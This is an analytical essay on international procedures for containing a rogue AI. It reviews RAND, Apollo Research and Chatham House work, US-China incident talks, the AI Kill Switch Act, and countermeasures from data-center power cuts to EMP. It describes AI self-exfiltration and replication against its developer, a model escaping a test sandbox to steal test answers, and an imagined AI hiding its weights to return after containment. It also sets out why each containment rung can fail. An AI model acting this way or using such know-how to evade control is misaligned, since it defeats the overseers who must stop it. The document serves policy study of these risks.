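# Critiques of International Playbooks for Containing a Rogue AI

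## What a containment playbook would commit governments to

An international containment playbook is a procedure that governments would agree on in advance for stopping an AI system that has escaped human control. It would specify who decides to act, what evidence they need, and what measures governments would then take, such as isolating networks, shutting down data centers or, at the extreme, cutting the power to a site. It has to be international because companies train and run AI models on computers in many countries, but a government can order a shutdown only on its own territory. Supporters regard this as ordinary emergency planning. Critics think the procedure would fail, governments would not carry it out, or having it would make the world more dangerous.

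Few critics have written specifically about an international playbook. Most of the arguments come from related debates about national kill switches, technical countermeasures and emergency agreements on other subjects, and some apply to an international playbook better than others.

### Terms

A *rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer, its operator and any government. A stolen model that thieves run for their own ends may be very dangerous, but it is not rogue under this definition, because the thieves are operators who control it. Police also have some idea how to deal with human criminals.

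*Loss of control* is the situation in which a rogue AI appears. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. "General-purpose" excludes narrower systems, such as a malfunctioning trading algorithm. "Potentially" makes a procedure harder to draft, because officials would have to act before a catastrophe, based on a judgment about what an AI might do next.

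*Containment* means stopping a rogue AI from operating or spreading, without necessarily removing every copy. *Neutralization* means removing or disabling it so that it does not come back when the containment measures end. The two differ because a trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, which will run on any suitable hardware. Unplugging a data center contains an AI running inside, but does not neutralize it if the weights are still on a disk in the building and a program there will start them again when the power returns.

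*Pre-authorization* means that governments consent to specified measures in advance, so they don't have to negotiate them during an incident. Without it, a playbook only lists measures that governments might discuss while the AI is running.

### One incident, from trigger to stand-down

No standard containment playbook exists. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments lacked even a common framework for analyzing loss of control, let alone for responding to it. But any playbook would need a trigger, a way to verify reports of an incident, a decision-maker, a list of measures, a rule for notifying other states and a rule for ending the response.

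A hypothetical AI developer has its headquarters in country A. It rents servers from one cloud company in country B and another in country C, where it found chips and cheap electricity. Its engineers notice that an agent, a model left to work through a long task by itself, has copied its own weights out of the company's account in B and is now running on servers in C, under a customer account that no employee opened. The engineers revoke its access, but new copies appear.

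The trigger is the event that brings the playbook into force. A plausible trigger is that a model has moved its weights to machines outside its developer's control and has resumed running after an attempt to stop it. A looser wording would alert three governments to every misconfigured test, and a stricter one would delay the response by hours. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the safety frameworks that AI companies had published. The trigger also depends on domestic reporting duties, because at this point only the developer knows about the incident, and it has commercial reasons to spend another hour trying to fix it quietly. The RAND researchers suggest that governments consider making such reports mandatory, and that they set up disclosure channels and protections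 for employees who come forward.

The next step is verification. Officials in A rely on the company's account of what happened, and officials in B and C rely on A's. B and C will want to rule out a software fault, a human intruder and, if relations are bad, a pretext for shutting down computers that A wants shut down. Technical teams from all three countries could examine access logs from the cloud company in B, records of network traffic and perhaps one of the running copies. But the logs contain other customers' business, and the running copy is the developer's most valuable secret. B and C also have little evidence of their own to check A's account against, since detection today rests largely on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited validation by outsiders. A playbook would therefore have to set a standard of proof and a deadline for meeting it, even though stronger proof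 takes longer to gather.

Somebody must then decide. A's minister can give orders to the developer but not to the cloud company in C. If the playbook leaves every state to decide for its own territory, the slowest government determines how long the last copies run. If a joint panel decides, C gives foreigners a say over its data centers. The usual solution is pre-authorization, in which C consents in advance to certain measures on certain evidence, and its duty officer has only to confirm that the conditions hold. Confirmation can still take a long time if the officer has doubts.

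The measures would probably range in severity from freezing the suspicious account, through disconnecting particular servers and isolating a whole data center, to cutting the power as a last resort. For each measure, the playbook needs to specify who carries it out, on what legal basis and for how long. The legal basis matters because in most places a cloud company will want to see a lawful order before it disconnects paying customers. C might have pre-authorized twelve hours of network isolation and left any decision to cut power to its cabinet. Even twelve hours would be serious if the same hall of servers held a hospital's patient records and a bank's payment system, and C's negotiators would have known that when they agreed to it. The list should also include ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection, though Somani and colleagues warn that these may not be enough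 against an AI, and that containment may fail altogether if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

Notification covers states not yet involved. Country D hosts none of the known copies, but its network engineers see a large data center in C disappear from the internet without explanation, and its armed forces may start to wonder why. D needs to know what has happened, what A, B and C are doing about it, and what to look for on its own servers. Telling D early gives it time to search, but it also means more people know while the facts are still uncertain and a leak could start a panic.

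The rules for standing down are the easiest part of a playbook to leave vague. Thirty hours in, technicians have wiped every copy they found in C but cannot account for one backup in B. The hospital wants its records, and someone has to pay the bank. If the playbook requires neutralization before anyone reconnects, the emergency may never end, because it is nearly impossible to prove that no copy survives. If it requires only a quiet period, somebody has to choose the length and take the blame if the AI returns.

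The *response time* is the time from the first detection to the last server going offline, and every part of the procedure before stand-down can add to it. The commitment is unusual. B and C would promise to switch off machines on their own soil, many of them in use by customers who have done nothing wrong, on evidence that came mostly from a foreign company. A would promise to tell other governments, perhaps including rivals, that one of its leading firms had lost control of its product.

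### Hotlines, kill switches and treaties

People often discuss playbooks alongside other instruments that would help much less in a rogue AI incident or would apply at a different time.

A hotline is in effect the notification part of a playbook without the rest. It would be worth having, because A's officials could reach C's within minutes. But it would commit C only to answering the call, and C's officials could reply that they would look into it.

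A kill switch is any technical or legal means of shutting an AI system down quickly, usually at one company or in one country. The developer in A used its own shutdown procedure when its engineers revoked the agent's access, which stopped everything running in the company's accounts but didn't affect copies elsewhere. A national kill switch, the subject of the debate over the US AI Kill Switch Act, would reach systems throughout A, but the copies in C would keep running. A playbook would be an agreement about when B and C use their switches too.

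A treaty limiting AI development is a form of *prevention*, which makes a loss of control less likely. Governments might, for example, cap the computing power used to train a model and inspect data centers to check compliance. If such limits had worked, the developer might never have built the agent. A treaty is burdensome because it binds its members every day, whereas a playbook requires little of them until someone invokes it. Governments can have both, and a treaty could include a playbook in case its limits fail.

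### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). The two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 25, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

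The United States and China made separate announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording differs slightly. The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing expected it "in" November. Neither quoted passage mentions shutting anything down. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, describes the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. That is consistent with the announcements if they are read as parallel statements of intent.

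Two months later, the channel still lacked most of what would make it usable. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public materials did not say who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. A playbook would have to settle these questions, among others. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. In a milder case, OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nothing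 public indicates whether Washington would have had to alert Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

The November dialogue was the obvious occasion to fill this in. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance it. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The leaders met on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum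 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a phrase but no containment measures that either side has made public. Officials may also have met separately in November, but no report of such a meeting has turned up. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents expected to meet again, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Other governments may have made arrangements among themselves that coverage of Washington and Beijing would miss. But a playbook without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies build the leading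 models, and so far those two have agreed to set up a line but not on what anyone must do after a call.

Even if governments went further and wrote out the whole procedure, critics would still raise four objections. First, a capable AI would spread, hide or do its damage before officials could detect it, verify the report, decide and act. Second, governments would stall or refuse to shut down their own data centers, and each would suspect the others of planning to do the same. Third, a plan on paper would reassure leaders who ought to be worried, and would draw money and political attention away from prevention. Fourth, the power to shut down data centers across borders is itself dangerous, because a shutdown can cut off hospitals by mistake or look to a rival like the start of an attack.

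## The case for agreeing procedures in advance

The argument for a playbook is that governments would have little time to respond during an incident. In the example of countries A, B and C, officials in A would have to find out who in C can order a data center offline, whether C's law allows it and what evidence C would accept, while the agent kept copying itself. The answers depend little on the incident, so the three governments could have settled them years earlier. The California congressman Ted Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" in *AI is already too powerful* (2026), an article promoting his bill for a national kill switch.

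Borders make the shortage of time worse. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the Wichita State University researcher Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that no nation could manage a major incident involving a widely spread AI without either the cooperation of other governments or a willingness to violate their sovereignty. If country A believes that the copies of the AI in country C threaten its own population, and C has agreed to nothing, A may decide to break into C's networks. Pre-authorization would give A an alternative to breaking in, as well as to waiting.

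In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the priorities of participants who had tried to manage a simulated AI crisis included agreeing on escalation thresholds beforehand and creating channels for governments to coordinate. This suggests that participants were uncomfortable improvising, though it doesn't show that the thresholds would work.

An agreed threshold could also let governments act before anyone is hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination. Several concern how much harm has occurred and whether it crosses borders. But governments would escalate at once if a developer lost control of a model, if the weights left its systems, or if the model helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear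 weapons. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The reasoning is that the time to intervene is short, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage, since a developer knows that its weights are gone but not what happens elsewhere as a result. Gomez and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI, by contrast, counts the loss of weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

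When the criteria were applied to ten incidents, five called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response. The only loss-of control case, which involved a misaligned autonomous agent, produced just an alert. That may have been the right result, but one case is little evidence on whether the loss-of-control trigger, which a containment playbook would depend on most, would work.

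### What RAND and Apollo Research recommend

Somani and colleagues, whose RAND report found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, recommend work on detection, escalation and containment. For detection, they want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognizing it. They also want governments to share information about where large computing resources are. In the example, this would tell C which of its data centers could run the escaped model. Researchers would improve the tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. For escalation, developers would write protocols, rehearse them regularly, and coordinate with governments across borders.

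The report gives less detailed advice on containment. It recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" measures and that everyone do more research on methods. Many of its other recommendations concern prevention, such as protecting model weights from theft and building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The report is best read as a list of what governments and companies would need before anyone could write a usable playbook.

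*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, focuses even more on prevention, despite its title. They reviewed 130 works, found no agreed definition of loss of control, and plotted twelve concrete scenarios by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. Most of the concrete scenarios in the literature were bounded, the degree at which a containment playbook would be most useful.

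Their practical advice is to limit where organizations deploy an AI, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. An agent that schedules hospital repairs, for instance, doesn't need to rent servers. Emergency response plans, which should be "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact", are one item in a list of governance measures.

The better argument for such plans rests on a forecast by Stix and colleagues. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to put increasingly capable AI into increasingly sensitive settings, until some system has, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control. After that, any misalignment or ordinary malfunction could trigger one, and they write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If they are right, prevention has to succeed every time, and it's hard to justify having no plan in case it fails.

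### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper goes into more detail about which measures fit which emergency. His definition of loss of control, borrowed from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers only cases in which nobody controls the AI and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it would be extremely costly, he argues, governments need a plan for containment, neutralization and recovery. If it would be impossible, no response plan will help, so infrastructure has to be changed beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if still extremely costly. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorization from a system under human control, and power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no software can bypass. The distinction is useful for planning but much less so during an incident,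 when officials might not know which case they face.

Among extremely damaging incidents, Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial incident, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to people's responses. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how AI systems interact or how much people depend on them. For example, automated agents might compete for electricity faster than any operator could intervene, or a society might rely on AI for so long that it was no longer willing to switch it off. The agent in countries A, B and C looks adversarial because it made new copies after its developer revoked its access.

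For accidents he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic interventions that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. These work because breaking the connection stops the trouble, and a market crash doesn't adapt to get around the trading halt. If a breaker fails or something tampers with it, the system should disconnect by default.

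An adversary might well look for a way around circuit breakers, so for adversarial incidents he recommends *escalatory measures*. Officials would first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and finally shut down infrastructure, with a higher level of authority approving each step. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. This escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where it was partly meant to signal resolve to an opponent, but here it is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate. Circuit breakers are politically easier to adopt because they resemble existing safety devices, while escalatory measures need the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security.

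Gruetzemacher then sorts both kinds of measure into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of a defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a human must approve |
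| 1: significant restriction | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

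Class 0 can include closing a single data center. He expects the next step up to be abrupt, because an AI that has spread beyond one site is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. This is a problem for a playbook because modest middle steps, such as closing a handful of named sites, are probably the easiest for governments to pre-authorize, but on his account they may rarely be enough.

He would choose the class of measures whose damage roughly matches the damage from the incident. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves them for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. He also requires approval from the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat is real, which he concedes may not come quickly.

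The response also depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A weak system with little access is a nuisance, but a swarm of weak agents across cloud servers and household devices could be very hard to eradicate. The worst case is an AI that is both capable and entrenched. Before a capable AI becomes entrenched, there is a short period after it escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify, which Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". Countries A, B and C are probably in this window. A playbook is most likely to work then, but governments would also have the least evidence to act on.

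His response also requires neutralizing the AI before anyone lifts containment, because an adversarial AI could prepare its own return. He imagines an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the AI, which can now learn from its failed first attempt. To prevent this, technicians could restart machines in a restricted diagnostic mode, or use a specialized AI to hunt for copies, an idea from RAND's study of technical countermeasures. The surest method is to leave some containment in place indefinitely or replace the hardware, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential. He offers no test for when neutralization is complete, so officials still would not know when to stand down.

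He also wants governments to make their own measures less harmful. Leaders would probably be more willing to order a shutdown if food, medicine and backup power would last through it. A credible threat of shutdown might even deter an AI that was considering seizing control. The point about leaders is plausible, but the one about deterrence is speculative because it depends on how a future AI would reason about risk.

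The framework leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, and critics of playbooks concentrate on these omissions. Gruetzemacher acknowledges them and names the missing discussion of international coordination as one of the framework's most significant limitations. He also says that response should still function if detection and verification work poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because Class 2 requires near certainty about what is happening. Officials would also have to tell an adversary from an accident, since a circuit breaker that resets quickly could let an adversary out again. Geopolitics would determine whether C carries out its part.

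### Building on existing institutions

Gruetzemacher says little about who would run the response. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argue that crisis governance works best through institutions that already exist. Their main example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had legal powers, expert staff and ways of monitoring the financial system. They contrast this with WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack, which led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

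Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft existed years before it had political support, which sped up the final agreement. An AI equivalent would fix the main obligations and technical language in advance, include modules that governments could match to the crisis, and rely on established bodies for enforcement. They also recommend emergency powers that take effect on defined triggers, private channels between decision-makers, and a formal crisis role for national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Teams of experts from allied countries' institutes could help diagnose an incident and coordinate the response.

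Most of this concerns the rules that governments might adopt after a crisis, and it supports a containment playbook only in part. The Kigali draft shortened a negotiation, but nobody needed an answer within hours. The financial crisis is better evidence, but central banks helped there because they had money, authority and practice, which a document alone would not supply. The crisis also hurt all the major economies at once, whereas a rogue AI might threaten A while C saw only the losses from a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments postpone difficult questions about enforcement and the limits of sovereignty until they approve an agreement, which is sensible for getting a draft written. But C can't pre-authorize containment unless it answers those questions before the incident.

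China is extending its existing emergency arrangements to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the authorities have used this framework for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

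Existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding measures for a loss of control, such as having computing providers watch for signs that a rogue AI is replicating and cut off the hardware it needs. These measures are not Chinese policy, and most of the paper is about prevention. Still, a foreign government negotiating a playbook with Beijing could connect it to an existing Chinese procedure. The two sides would have to agree how Chinese severity levels correspond to everyone else's and whether a warning from abroad could trigger the Chinese procedure.

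### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the case for agreeing procedures in advance has taken the form of a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Congress had not then reached consensus on a federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

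The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a serious incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, concealing its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. A company that disobeyed could be penalized up to $20 million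 a day.

Lieu's main example is the US government's June 2026 order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials used export controls, which he calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users around the world. His bill would let them slow a model down or restrict it first. He compares this to regulators recalling cars and ordering contaminated food off the shelves. He also argues that brakes allow cars to go fast. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is a sign of political appeal, but it is not evidence that the switch would work on a model that had already escaped.

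It isn't clear that the bill's new emergency power would have been available in either of Lieu's own examples. He and Moran cite a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sealed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to its test. But the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the model got out, and OpenAI could argue that it hadn't. Officials issued the June order because they were worried about weak safeguards, before any incident of the kinds the bill lists.

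The bill would give companies fifteen days to report an incident, which is far too slow for containment. Zhang and colleagues note that California's law requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill would also require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights. That would help investigators, but it means the bill provides for containment and not neutralization.

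Lieu's argument about improvisation also applies to an international playbook, but the analogy with product recalls is weaker, because a recall relies on a regulator that the manufacturer must obey. Washington can fine a company at home for ignoring an order, but no one could impose a comparable penalty on country C.

### The limits that proponents concede

None of these proponents claims that a playbook would stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Gruetzemacher sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, because no response plan can address them. Stix and colleagues say that the most robust course is to avoid giving highly advanced AI the opportunity to cause a loss of control. Apollo Research, in its summary of their report, warns that even the report's preventive measures may become less effective as capabilities and commercial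 pressure grow. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act but said that more work is needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments to agree on rules before a crisis, but consider that nearly impossible under present conditions. The case for a playbook is strongest for an AI that is capable enough to escape but still depends on computers that governments can find and switch off.

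Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can build safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. But engineers would have to install those safeguards well before an incident, and he acknowledges that an AI might still get past them by persuading or manipulating the people in charge.

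## The objection that a capable AI would outrun any procedure

Critics who say governments are too slow to contain a rogue AI may mean several things. The AI could copy itself to new machines faster than officials can decide what to do. The available measures could miss some of the copies. The AI could hide until it was too late to stop it, or it could know the published plan and prepare for it. These claims should be assessed separately because a remedy for one may not address another. Automatic shutdowns, for instance, would save time but can't respond to an AI that nobody has noticed.

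Most of these arguments come from writing about kill switches, American law and measures the United States might take alone. The arguments about what an AI could do apply fairly well to an international playbook, but those about what one government can't do by itself apply less well.

### Copies against the clock

The agent in countries A, B and C can illustrate the problem of speed. Suppose it starts with one installation, meaning a running copy together with the hardware it needs, and the number of installations doubles every six hours. These figures are illustrative and not a forecast. After *t* hours there are 2^(t/6) installations, so governments would face these numbers when they finally acted:

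| Response time | Doublings | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 16 |
| 48 hours | 8 | 256 |
| 72 hours | 12 | 4,096 |

The number of installations governments would face depends on the ratio of their response time to the doubling time. If the number doubled every six hours, a 72-hour response would face about two thousand times as many installations as a six-hour response. Starting from one installation, governments that took 72 hours would find only two or three if the number doubled every two days. If it doubled every hour, they would find 64 even if they responded in six hours.

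Incomplete removal makes the problem worse. If the three governments take 72 hours and then wipe 99% of the 4,096 installations in one coordinated sweep, about 41 survive. Those need 6.6 doublings, or about 40 hours, to grow a hundredfold and make up the loss. A second sweep would have to come within those 40 hours to keep the total from passing 4,096. If every sweep took 72 hours to organize, governments would make progress only by missing fewer than one installation in 4,096.

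Real growth would be less regular. It couldn't stay exponential for long, because a leading model needs specialized chips, and somebody owns those chips and pays for their electricity. Copying also takes time. A one-terabyte file needs more than two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and about nine days at ten megabits per second. But a single hijacked cloud account might supply a hundred installations at once. The number of copies is also a poor measure of harm, since one copy inside an electricity company could do more harm than a thousand idle ones.

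Nobody knows what the doubling time of a future rogue AI would be, but some people at the leading companies expect rapid spread. Andreasen (2026) reports in *They Deleted the Brake* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in September that within six months a swarm of AI agents could seize the open internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast doesn't include a rate of spread that a playbook's drafters could plan around.

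Official procedures, however, take days. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a proposal that would require incidents to be reported to a federal department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Like the fifteen days in the AI Kill Switch Act, these periods suit oversight better than containment.

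The obvious reply is to automate the first few hours of the response. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It told Axios, for *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), that it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitoring other AIs. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests simpler mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, that would trip automatically and cut the power in an emergency. This is one individual's proposal, and any such device would still need a reliable signal to trip it.

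An automatic measure can be valuable even if it doesn't stop the AI. Suppose that after six hours, when there are two installations, an automatic freeze on new cloud accounts slows the doubling time from six hours to 24. If governments then deliberate for another 66 hours, they face about 13 installations instead of 4,096. Slowing the AI automatically is probably the best answer to the objection about speed, because it lets ministers keep the decisions they would be reluctant to hand to a machine.

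An automatic measure works only where somebody has installed it, though. OpenAI's monitor can stop agents on systems that OpenAI controls, but the copies in C are running under another company's account. As Axios points out, a strong AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut off in one place. An automatic response across borders would require C to let a signal from a foreign company's monitor slow down C's cloud providers before any official had checked it.

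### Three measures with global reach

If copies of the AI have spread around the world, governments might look for a measure that reaches all of them at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three candidates: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI. He assumed that the AI was, or would soon be, globally distributed and that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, so he left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, even though these would make up most of a playbook.

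The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear warheads exploding at high altitude. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, it would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which could permanently damage small electronic components. But buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and the materials used for large computing facilities may protect them considerably. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

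It would also take many warheads, because each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. By his estimate, covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. The pulses might also harm people more than the AI by destroying the power grids and computers needed to fight it, and nuclear-armed states might retaliate.

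Vermeer notes that if officials know where the AI is running, they would probably do better to cut the power there. The pulse is therefore worth considering mainly when they don't know the location, which is also when they would need the most warheads. He doubts that the pulse is viable.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One approach is to disrupt routing, the system by which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the large backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, there is no published list of them, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

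The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be easier to shut down. Its 13 root servers are run by 12 organizations, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many other servers store the same information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and software can connect to a numerical address without looking up a name.

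The remaining option is to disable the physical connections, which include more than a thousand exchange points (the buildings where networks connect to one another) and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables could probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private connections would still carry some traffic. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organize its neutralization without the internet.

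In the doubling example, a partial shutdown would lengthen the doubling time, perhaps by a lot. But it would also lengthen the response time, because officials in A, B and C use the same networks to find each other's copies.

Vermeer's third candidate is specialized AI, in two versions. "Digital vermin" would replicate across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter/killer could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could, and this advantage might be decisive. But a tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control, and the restrictions that kept it safe might make it lose. Digital vermin would ideally have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them.

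Vermeer thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than the alternatives, though still highly speculative. He suggests using the measures in layers, starting with specialized AI, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever remains, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The layers could conflict, because a hunter/killer AI would need many of the connections that an internet shutdown would close.

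He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, so prevention is essential. Critics of playbooks can fairly cite this as evidence that no measure reaches every copy. But he also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand, because measures that one country takes alone are risky and probably insufficient. Several of the obstacles he describes arise when one country acts alone. For example, Washington can't give orders to a backbone company in country C, but that country's government may be able to. An agreement would improve the odds of containment without making it complete, because it would do nothing about the shielding of buildings or the many private connections.

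### Cutting the power

A government may lack the legal power to shut an AI down quickly even if it knows which building the AI is in. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. The paper covers only US domestic authority, not international coordination.

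They place a power cut at the top of a ladder of six increasingly drastic responses, each of which could fail for its own reasons:

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or people aren't watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection, canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
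| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware that the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, owners of shared data centers | One missed connection is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
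| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

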